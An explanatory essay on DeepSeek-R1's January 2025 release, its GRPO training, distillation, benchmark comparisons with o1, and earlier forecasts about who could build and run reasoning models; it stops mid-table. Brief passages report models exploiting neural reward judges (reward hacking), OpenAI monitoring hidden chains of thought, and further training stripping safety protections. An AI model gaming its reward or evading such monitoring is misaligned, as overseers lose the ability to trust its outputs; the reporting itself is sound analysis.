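# DeepSeek-R1 as a test of predictions about the spread of reasoning models

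## What is a reasoning model, and what did DeepSeek release in January 2025?

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out many intermediate steps before it gives an answer. The American company OpenAI had announced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, four months earlier, and offered it only through its own service. DeepSeek published R1 as files that anyone could download and run. The two models scored about the same on tests of mathematics and competitive programming. A week after R1's release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company had before.

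### Training compute and inference compute

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developer first trains a base model, which learns only to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions or to reason. Training compute is the total computation used in all these stages, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses to answer requests. The developer pays for training compute once, while whoever runs the model pays for inference compute with every request.

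Training compute is like the years a student spends studying for an exam, and inference compute is like the minutes they spend on each question. More study helps, and so does using all the time allowed to draft and check answers instead of writing down the first thing that comes to mind. Before o1, developers had put most of their effort into training.

The intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes are called its chain of thought. The model may try a method, reach a contradiction, then go back and try another. Every token takes computation, so a longer chain uses more inference compute. Inference scaling means using more inference compute to get better answers. Majority voting is a cruder form of it that also works on ordinary language models. It samples many answers to one question and keeps the most frequent.

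### What OpenAI showed in September 2024

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* made the case for inference scaling public with two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. The first showed that accuracy rose with the amount of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries answers and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn a reward. The second showed that accuracy also rose with the amount of computation the trained model spent per question.

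Both charts plot compute on a logarithmic axis, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute. The two axes probably differ greatly in scale, since a company can spend far more on one training run than on one answer.

Scores on the 2024 AIME give some idea of how much extra computation improves accuracy. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one answer per problem. Taking a majority vote among 64 answers raised o1's score by nine points, to 83%. Using a separately trained scoring function to pick the best of 1,000 answers raised it another ten points, to 93%.

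Those scores came from a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use yet. OpenAI released o1-preview that day, an early version that solved about 45% of the same problems with one attempt at each. OpenAI (2024) introduced it as the first of a series "designed to spend more time thinking before they respond". Five days later, users could send it at most 50 queries a week.

The gains were also uneven. OpenAI reported that human graders did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some ordinary writing tasks. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, found only modest scores on it and asked why they were so much lower than the AIME results.

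OpenAI showed o1's users a model-written summary of the chain of thought, not the chain itself. It wanted to monitor the raw chain for signs of problems such as manipulation. That required not training the chain to follow policy or suit users' preferences, and OpenAI did not want to show users a chain without that training. It also listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. Competitors could use visible chains of thought to train their own models.

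When DeepSeek put a preview of its reasoning model online in November 2024, users could watch the steps in its chain of thought appear in real time, as The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* pointed out. R1 also let users see the chain.

### Open weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set by training. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. OpenAI kept o1's weights on its own servers and offered the model through ChatGPT and an API, which lets other programs send requests. OpenAI could therefore decide who used o1, how often, at what price and with what filters, and could withdraw it at any time.

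DeepSeek researchers Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1*, the paper that describes the model, that they took o1's scores from OpenAI's published reports instead of running the tests themselves because o1's API was hard to reach from mainland China.

Open weights are parameters that a developer has published so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Once people have copies, the developer cannot recall them, meter them or see how they are used. The weights also don't include the filter on DeepSeek's own online service, which checks conversations against a list of keywords and passes suspicious ones to a second model that decides whether to retract the reply. On DeepSeek's in-house safety test of 1,120 questions, Guo and colleagues counted 25.2% of R1's answers as unsafe without this filter, which is how downloaders receive the model, and 8.5% with it.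 The researchers recommend that others build a similar filter, but the published files don't enforce this. They also acknowledge that further training could remove the model's internal protections.

DeepSeek called the release "fully open-source". Its announcement listed code, models and a technical report but no training data, so "open weights" is the more exact term.

### From preview to release

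On 20 November 2024 DeepSeek (2024) put DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview on its chat site. The company claimed that the model matched o1-preview on the AIME and on MATH, a larger set of competition problems, and promised open models later. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the preview was a different model from R1, with fewer parameters and a different base model.

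The preview showed the same kind of curve as o1. According to DeepSeek figures reported in DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Takes On OpenAI, Robots Fold Laundry*, its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 21% with under 1,000 tokens to 66.7% with over 100,000. Website users could not set how long the model reasoned.

OpenAI announced the full o1 on 5 December 2024, at first for paying subscribers, along with a new $200-a-month tier with unlimited access (VentureBeat, 2024). It then released a retrained version, dated 17 December, to a restricted group of developers. This version came with a new setting for how long the model reasons before it answers (OpenAI, 2024). DeepSeek compared R1 with the 17 December version.

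On 26 December 2024, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024), a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text and does not write long chains of thought by default. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, mainly with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 46 days after the full o1 and a little over four months after o1-preview. It published the code and weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them, and explicitly allowed training other models on R1's output (DeepSeek, 2025). It also sold API access at $2.19 per million output tokens, so a 10,000-token chain of thought cost about two cents.

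R1 is too big for a home computer because its weights alone take up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. But DeepSeek also released six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. DeepSeek started from open-weight models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. The smallest run on an ordinary laptop. DeepSeek claimed that the two largest matched o1-mini, OpenAI's cheaper reasoning model. The licensing of the distilled models is a little more complicated than the announcement suggests, because they also carry the terms of the models they were built from, either Apache 2.0 or Meta's Llama licence, as the software company Modular notes on its page for R1.

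### R1's scores beside o1's

Guo and colleagues give these figures for one answer per question:

| Test | Subject | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 (17 December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | High-school competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
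| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

By late 2026, R1 and o1 are far behind the strongest models, which solve much harder problems than the ones used for these scores.

"On par with o1" was a fair description of R1's mathematics and contest programming in January 2025. R1's lead on the AIME was less than a tenth of a question on a fifteen-question paper, so the two models tied. R1 was behind o1 on science questions, further behind on code editing, and far behind on factual recall, where longer reasoning helps little if the model never learned the fact.

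These numbers are only a rough comparison. Each company tested its own model. DeepSeek's figures for o1 match OpenAI's December page for most of the table, but on SimpleQA DeepSeek gives 47.0% and OpenAI gives 42.6%. OpenAI's page also labels the second mathematics test MATH rather than MATH-500. DeepSeek removed training text that overlapped with the test questions, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot catch paraphrases and that tests from before 2024 may have leaked into the training data. Comparing one answer from each model also does not hold inference compute equal.

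Some evidence came from outside the two companies. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in the site's ranking that corrects for the length and formatting of answers.

### The fall in Nvidia's shares

When the stock market reacted on Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares closed down 16.86%, a loss of $589 billion in market value, according to Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). NBC DFW and others rounded this to "close to $600 billion". Reports of the fall differ mostly because they were written at different times of day. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025), a Fortune article first published before noon in New York, reported a 15% fall. The loss was the largest one-day loss in history at the time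 in dollars. In percentage terms, it was Nvidia's worst day only since March 2020, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history* recorded. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, which depend on Nvidia's chips for their data-centre business, each fell by at least 8.7%.

Investors feared that if DeepSeek could do this cheaply, spending so much on AI data centres might be a mistake. But R1 had been public for a week by then, and V3 for a month, so the fall is better evidence of when investors noticed than of what the model could do. Nvidia responded by praising R1 as "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling", another name for inference scaling. Nvidia sells chips, so it stands to benefit if each answer takes more computation.

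### Why the release was a test

Since September 2024, people had been predicting who would be able to build reasoning models, who would be able to use them, and whether governments could keep track of them. Outsiders could do little to check these predictions with o1 alone, because OpenAI kept the model's weights, reasoning and costs private. DeepSeek made more of this public with R1.

R1's reported cost was low, but the figure that caught the public's attention was for V3. Before R1 came out, DeepLearning.AI had already called V3's "shockingly low training cost" the larger story in *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*. If the figure is accurate, it bears on how many companies could afford to do the same.

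Anyone with enough hardware could run the models, read all of their reasoning and train other models on it. The full R1 required a server with several high-end chips, but the small distilled models could run on a laptop.

Users could also add inference compute. From December, OpenAI's customers could do this through a setting, within limits OpenAI chose and on machines it could monitor. Someone with R1's weights can ask it the same question 64 times and take the most common answer. At DeepSeek's API price, with reasoning chains of 10,000 tokens, that would have cost about $1.40 per question, and none of the added compute would count toward R1's training compute.

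## What had been predicted about who would get reasoning models?

Pilz, Heim and Brown described in general terms how AI capabilities spread from the richest companies to everyone else in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), the year before o1 came out. Claims about reasoning models began in September 2024. Most are in forum posts and comments, so they are less careful than a paper would be. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) covers much of the same ground, but he finished it on 12 February 2025, three weeks after R1's release and too late to count as a prediction.

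### Who gets there first, and who follows

Training an AI model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues put this down to two trends. Chips do more computation per dollar, and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. They write the relationship as

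p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts the money into a number of operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance, p. Both functions improve over time.

The money needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year, so more people can afford it. This is the access effect. The performance that a given budget buys also rises each year, which is the performance effect. The same improvements cause both, so small developers reach the level where the big ones used to be while the big ones move further ahead.

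Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three kinds of actor and an unspecified "Capability X". A large compute investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, such as an ordinary large company, spends a fair amount but doesn't try to lead. A compute-limited actor could be an academic group or a single person. The figures below are made up, because the original example has none. They are based on budgets of $100 million, $10 million and $1 million, and a tenfold fall in training costs at each step.

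| Time | Cost of training a model with X | Who can afford it | What the large investor's $100 million buys, at starting prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | Nobody | $100 million of training |
| 1 | $100 million | The large investor | $1 billion |
| 2 | $10 million | The secondary actor too | $10 billion |
| 3 | $1 million | Everyone, including the academic group | $100 billion |

By the last step, all three have X, but the large investor can train a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start and has probably found several new capabilities on the way.

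The model also gives a rough estimate of how long followers wait. If the cost of a capability falls k-fold each year, and the leader spends r times as much as a follower, the follower reaches it log r / log k years later. Pilz and colleagues cite studies in which compute per dollar doubled about every two years and the compute needed for image recognition halved every nine months. Together, those rates would cut costs about 3.6-fold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would then be about 22 months behind. To be only four months behind, a follower would need about two thirds of the leader's budget.

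Language models may not follow the rates for image recognition, so these delays are only illustrative. But if a company with far less money catches up within a few months, something other than falling costs has probably helped it.

Pilz and colleagues' three-actor example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets efficiency improvements at the same time, and that nobody can use a model they didn't train. They also consider what happens when these assumptions are relaxed. In reality, the leaders' budgets were growing quickly and leading companies had become more secretive, and both changes lengthen the wait for followers. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but it published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4. GPT-4's improvements could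 reach other companies only through leaks, employees who changed jobs, or someone else having the same idea.

Open weights shorten the delay before others get a capability. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Llama 2. When Meta published its parameters in July 2023, people who could never have paid for the training got the model at once. In the table, if the secondary actor trains a model with X at time 2 and publishes the weights, the academic group also gets X at time 2.

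Some tasks have a performance ceiling that leaves a leader no room to improve. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that extra compute barely improved the leaders' results while everyone else caught up. Exams have ceilings too, so a follower that matches the leader's test scores may still be some way behind. Two models that both score 97% on a mathematics test, for example, could be far apart on harder problems.

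Pilz and colleagues were mainly interested in dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If the largest spenders usually find these first, governments can deal with the worst risks for a while by overseeing a few companies. Much of the 2024 argument over training-compute thresholds rested on the same assumption. The delay before others catch up also gives everyone time to prepare defences, though how useful this is depends on how long the delay lasts.

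### How far behind were open models?

Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, tried to measure how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones, and Time reported its findings in November 2024. Ben Cottier, who led the work, said that the best open model performed about as well as closed models had a year earlier. His team compared the benchmark scores and training compute of hundreds of notable models released since 2018. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out. Epoch's researchers called the lag a "window" in which governments and AI companies could assess new capabilities before they appeared in open models.

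Epoch's one-year figure measured past lags and was not a forecast about o1. If the same lag held, an open-weight model would match o1-preview in September 2025 and the full o1 in December 2025. With a 16-month lag, like Llama's, the dates would be January and April 2026.

The figure might not hold for reasoning models, because it came from models that developers had improved mostly through more and better training on text. OpenAI had added reasoning by a method it didn't publish, which could make the wait longer. But if the method worked on base models that other companies already had, those companies could build on them, and the wait could be much shorter. Time also noted that the gap might shrink if Meta released its next model, Llama 4, with open weights, and that open models sometimes matched closed ones with less compute because algorithms had improved.

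Elizabeth Seger, director of digital policy at the British think tank Demos, told Time that if the gap between open and closed models grows, new dangers will appear first in closed models, which are easier to regulate because a company controls each one. If the gap narrows, she said, governments have to decide whether and how to regulate open models, for which there is "no central, regulatable entity".

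### Who could afford to run one?

Even when a model is available, someone has to pay for the inference compute to run it. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, argued on 14 January 2025, six days before R1, that reasoning models would be expensive to use and that this was mildly good news for safety. He made the argument in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (Kidd, 2025) on the discussion forum LessWrong, and warned readers that he had written the post quickly and was "far from an expert" on its topics.

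Kidd's main evidence was o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, announced in December 2024. At its highest setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle on ARC-AGI, the benchmark on which o1-preview had scored only modestly. Kidd estimated that frontier models would cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had expected.

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, had warned that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. Kidd thought this much less plausible if each copy cost thousands of dollars per task, at least for the first such systems.

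The other consequence was that reasoning models would be easier to steal. Extra inference can stand in for extra parameters, so Kidd expected a future reasoning model to be smaller than an ordinary model with the same abilities. One proposed defence against spies is to limit how much data can leave the data centre where a company keeps its weights, and a smaller file is more likely to fit under the limit. But a thief would then have to run the model, which Kidd thought would be hard "unless you are very wealthy". A terrorist group would struggle to get much output from it. A state could afford more output, but a rival state with more chips and electricity could still outcompete it.

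The same reasoning applies to weights that developers give away, since a downloaded model costs as much to run as a stolen one. Pilz and colleagues had made the related point in 2023 that even when followers have models almost as good as the leader's, the leader can use its larger supply of inference compute to run more copies, or faster ones.

But Kidd also wrote in the same post that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year. At that rate, a $3,000 task would cost $300 after one year and $3 after three, so the protection wouldn't last long. One commenter also brought up the falling costs and added that rogue groups had never been the main concern. The commenter worried more about a leading company or a government, either of which could afford to run a great many fast AIs.

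Kidd's last point was about US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China. He expected companies to use different chips for training and inference, because specialised hardware is cheaper for each job, and wrote that export controls would probably have to adapt. He would be wrong if companies kept using the same chips for both, or if the existing controls already covered the chips that mattered for inference.

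*Beware of the new scaling paradigm*, a September 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew a much more worrying conclusion from o1. It warned that because more inference compute can substitute for more training compute, the next open-weight models might reach a new level of capability, and rogue actors could use them to cause a major incident.

Vladimir Nesov made a similar argument that month about Llama 4. In *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, he wrote that an open-weight model of the next size up "might initially look approximately as tame as current models", but he thought it could become more capable with further training. Developers had relied on people to write or grade much of the data for the later stages of training, which was slow. Nesov thought that models which understood text as well as GPT-4 or o1 might soon generate most of this data themselves, so the later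 stages could become automatic and use far more compute. If he was right, release-day tests would be a poor guide to what a model could do after other people had trained it further.

Everyone in this debate accepted that more inference makes a model more capable, but they disagreed about who could pay for enough of it to do something harmful. o3's price for a hard puzzle is very weak evidence on that question, because a criminal might need much less reasoning than o3 used, or might only need a cheap model that had already learned to reason well.

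### Would chips or secrecy keep others out?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, known for essays on what happens as AI models get larger, replied that Kidd had missed the main use of a reasoning model, which was to train the next model. OpenAI could use o1's answers for this as well as sell them.

In rough outline, a model would attempt a hard problem and find the right answer after many dead ends. Someone would then remove the dead ends, leaving a clean solution. The next model would train on many of these solutions and learn to reach such answers with much less searching. It could then use its own search on harder problems, and the process would repeat.

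Gwern compared this to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Training it took a lot of computation, but the finished program needed very little search to play better than any human. By analogy, a company whose reasoning model was 1,000 times too expensive to sell could keep it private and train a successor on its output. Repeating this could get the cost down to 100 times, then 10, then below where it started, and outsiders might never see the models in between.

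Gwern also doubted that users could get far by adding inference to a fixed model. Search improves results quickly at first, but the gains level off, and further improvement requires a better model. If search alone were enough, Gwern argued, computers would have mastered chess in the 1960s, because they could easily examine more positions than a grandmaster.

Gwern and Kidd disagreed about who would bear most of the expense of reasoning models. Kidd expected users to pay with every question. Gwern expected developers to spend most of the money in huge data centres, before selling a finished model that was cheap to run. On Gwern's account, ordinary people could afford to use a reasoning model, but very few companies could afford to make the best ones.

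Gwern thought DeepSeek would not be among those companies. "Let DeepSeek chase their tail lights", Gwern wrote, because DeepSeek couldn't get the big computers it would need once research on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) began to pay for itself. Gwern predicted that DeepSeek would fall behind later, as producing each new generation of models took more computation, but did not claim that it would fail to match o1.

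The comment predates R1. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quoted its argument about training data on 16 January, four days before R1's release. He didn't quote the remark about DeepSeek, so its date is a little less certain. But Gwern later added notes on R1's price and marked them as edits. The remark about DeepSeek has no such mark, which suggests it was in the original comment.

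A commenter called wassname replied that other companies would surely do the same. The open-source community already seemed close. Silicon Valley companies struggle to keep secrets because they often hire each other's staff, and because of spies. Outsiders could also distil the leader's models and start from the level the leader had paid to reach.

Pilz and colleagues had seen job changes as one of the few ways left for methods to spread, and wassname thought that job changes and other routes would be enough. But wassname's reply may be less of a prediction than it looks. Another commenter in the thread asks how long after o3 "DeepSeek R1" had come, so at least part of the discussion probably took place after R1's release. Even before then, anyone writing in January knew that DeepSeek had a reasoning model, because its preview had been online since November.

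Several commenters argued that Gwern's process was limited because it needs a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Checking answers is fairly easy for programs and for mathematics problems with a known answer, much harder for a summary of a book, and impossible for a question about what the economy would have done under a different policy. If the commenters were right, OpenAI and its imitators would progress quickly in mathematics and programming and much more slowly elsewhere.

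OpenAI had already tried to make distillation harder by hiding o1's chain of thought from users. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quotes the company's explanation, which lists user experience, monitoring and competitive advantage. According to OpenAI, the hidden chain lets it "read the mind" of the model only if the chain is legible and faithfully reflects how the model reaches its answer. Willison found the policy frustrating for developers, who had to pay for reasoning tokens they couldn't see.

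Of these reasons, only competitive advantage implies a prediction about other developers. Hiding the chain protects OpenAI only if competitors would learn something valuable from it that they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Someone who trains a model on o1's final answers can copy its conclusions but doesn't see the steps that led to them. A competitor that found its own way to train a model to reason wouldn't need OpenAI's chains. Once any developer showed the full reasoning of a comparable model, imitators could train on that instead.

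### Five predictions to test

Some of these claims are too vague to check as originally written. The versions below are more specific, and each comes with evidence that would count against it.

1. The companies that spend most on compute will reach a new reasoning capability first, and others will follow as costs fall. This applies the 2023 model of Pilz and colleagues to reasoning. A much smaller spender that got there first would count against it. So would one that followed within a few months, unless copying, open weights or a ceiling on the tests could explain the short delay.

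2. An open-weight model will match o1 about a year after OpenAI's release, between September and December 2025. This extends Epoch AI's estimate of November 2024. A match many months earlier or later would count against it, but a single model could be an exception, so the delays for later models matter as well.

3. Other developers will reproduce o1's reasoning, either by finding a similar method or by distilling a model that already has it. This was wassname's view in January 2025, and OpenAI's decision to hide the chain of thought was partly an attempt to prevent it. If only one or two companies managed it after a year or more of trying, that would count against the prediction.

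4. Even people who have the weights of a strong reasoning model will get little out of it unless they are very wealthy. Kidd argued this on 14 January 2025, while *Beware of the new scaling paradigm* had warned of nearly the opposite. Individuals or small groups getting answers as good as o1's, on hardware they could afford to buy or rent, would count against Kidd.

5. A shortage of advanced chips will stop DeepSeek from keeping up with the leading American companies. Gwern argued this in January 2025. R1 alone can't settle it, because Gwern expected the shortage to matter more with each new generation. The prediction would fail if DeepSeek stayed only a few months behind over several generations while it still had far less computing power than its American rivals.

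## How did DeepSeek train the model to reason, and how easily could others copy it?

OpenAI had disclosed that it trained o1 by reinforcement learning, but not which problems it used or how it scored the model's attempts. Guo and colleagues describe both for DeepSeek's models in *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. It then used R1-Zero's answers to help train R1.

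### R1-Zero: trial and error

DeepSeek started from V3's base model and used a short template to instruct it to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The model got no worked examples to imitate. The questions came from mathematics, programming, science and logic, and a program could check each answer. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

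At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program gave every answer two rewards of equal weight. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one or, for code, whether it passed its tests. The format reward depended on whether the model had used the markers. Neither reward scored the reasoning itself. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to score answers, because over a long training run a model tends to find answers that such a network wrongly scores highly, a problem known as reward hacking.

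The training algorithm is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is the answer's reward, G is the number of answers in the group (16 for R1-Zero) and std is the standard deviation. Here is how it works out for a group of four, counting only the accuracy reward, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

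| Group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 3 wrong | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 right, 2 wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 right, 1 wrong | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| All right or all wrong | 1 or 0 | 0 | No signal | No signal |

The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A right answer to a question that the model usually gets wrong has the largest effect. If all the answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing about accuracy from it. So the method needs a base model that already gets some answers right.

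To make the change, GRPO adjusts the model to maximise the average, over the group, of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL

Here ρ_i is the probability that the adjusted model gives to answer i, divided by the probability that the model gave that answer when writing it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to change the model too much based on one batch. The last term penalizes drifting from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move far from its starting point.

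An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation. When DeepSeek compared the two on a small coding model, PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. A competitor who didn't know about GRPO could therefore probably have used PPO successfully.

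R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, generating about 5.3 million answers. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one answer per problem, and reached 86.7% with a majority vote over several answers. On the hardest problems in MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%.

The answers also got longer, growing from hundreds to thousands of tokens of reasoning. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. In one example, which DeepSeek calls an "aha moment", the model stops partway through an equation and starts again.

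DeepSeek overstates its case when it describes the growth in length as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". It didn't reward the model for writing more, but at step 8,200 it doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and it reports that both length and performance jumped as a result.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics and unpleasant to use. It switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning, which was hard to read anyway, and it was poor at writing and at following instructions. DeepSeek dealt with these problems in four stages:

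1. DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's chains of thought that led to correct answers. Human annotators and V3 rewrote them in a conversational style, and DeepSeek trained V3's base model on the result. This gave the new model a readable way of reasoning to start from.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems again, with an added reward for the share of words in the right language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek thought readability was worth it.
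3. The model from stage 2 answered a large set of reasoning questions several times each, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct answers. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, then trained V3's base model afresh on all 800,000. The aim was a model that could do more than solve puzzles.
4. A last round of reinforcement learning combined the checkable problems with general requests. For the general requests, DeepSeek did use neural networks as judges of helpfulness and safety. It brought them in only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them when training went on longer.

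DeepSeek tested the model after each stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
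| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's ability on the AIME. The model's AIME score fell 19 points in stage 1 and recovered in the later stages. R1-Zero scored higher than R1 on the science questions and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where it got 88.1% to R1's 78.8%. R1 was much better than R1-Zero at contest programming and much more pleasant to use.

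A competitor that only wanted a good mathematics solver could have stopped after the first training run. To build a product that rivaled o1, it would also have needed annotators, tens of thousands of ranked answers to train the reward models, and a large stock of ordinary training examples. DeepSeek already had much of this from V3.

Stage 3 resembles the process that Gwern had expected OpenAI to run in private, in which one model's successful answers become the next model's training data. DeepSeek did one round of this and published the method. It also tried to imitate AlphaZero more closely by searching through possible continuations of an answer, but gave up. Text can continue in far more ways than a chess game can, and DeepSeek couldn't train a network that reliably judged which partial answers were promising. It also tried and failed to reward each step of the reasoning separately, partly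 because it is hard to define a step or to tell whether it is right. Publishing these failures probably saved other developers some time.

### Distillation into small models

DeepSeek used a much simpler method to make its six small models. It trained existing Qwen and Llama models to reproduce the 800,000 examples from stage 3, going through the data two or three times, with no reinforcement learning. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME. GPT-4o scored 9.3% in the same comparison.

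Could a small model have learned to reason directly, without R1 as a teacher? To find out, DeepSeek ran large-scale reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, for more than 10,000 steps. It compared the result with the model of the same size that it had distilled from R1:

| Test | Reinforcement learning on the small model | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
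| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation worked better than reinforcement learning on every test, and much better on the hard ones. This is probably because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces occasionally, and a small model rarely produces a long chain of reasoning that works. A distilled model has hundreds of thousands of good chains to imitate, so it doesn't have to find them itself. When DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters in early experiments, their answers grew longer but became repetitive, and their AIME scores didn't improve.

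The comparison leaves out the computation used to train R1, which distillation depends on, but anyone who downloads R1 gets the benefit of it for free. For a developer with little money, imitation was therefore cheaper and more effective, as long as someone else had published a strong reasoning model. DeepSeek warns that going beyond human intelligence may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

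### Who else managed it?

At least one other company found much the same method without help from DeepSeek's paper. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published *Kimi k1.5* (2025) in the same month as R1, reporting a model that scored 77.5% on the AIME. Moonshot also used fairly simple reinforcement learning, with no tree search and no second network to predict rewards. Unlike DeepSeek with R1-Zero, Moonshot first trained its model on examples of long reasoning, so it didn't reproduce the experiment of starting reinforcement learning from a base model. Moonshot described its method but didn't release the weights, so outsiders couldn't build on the model as they could on R1.

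Alibaba's Qwen team had released the weights of a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in 2024, without explaining how it worked. It scored 50% on the AIME. Google also had one by then, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Counting OpenAI, five developers had reasoning models by the end of January 2025.

Others tried to train a reasoning model as cheaply as possible. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,029 questions and had Google's model write out its reasoning for each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that a Qwen model could already solve, then picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long chains of reasoning. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on those 1,000 took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. At rental prices of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $14 to $21.

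The small bill covers only the final training run. The team also had to pay for, or get free access to, 59,000 answers from Google's model, and run many experiments on which questions to keep. Training on 1,000 questions chosen at random, or for length or variety alone, gave AIME scores around 30 points lower on average than training on the team's final selection. Training on all 59,000 gave scores little better than that selection did.

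Muennighoff and colleagues set their model beside others of the same size, and R1:

| Model | Source of its reasoning | Training examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
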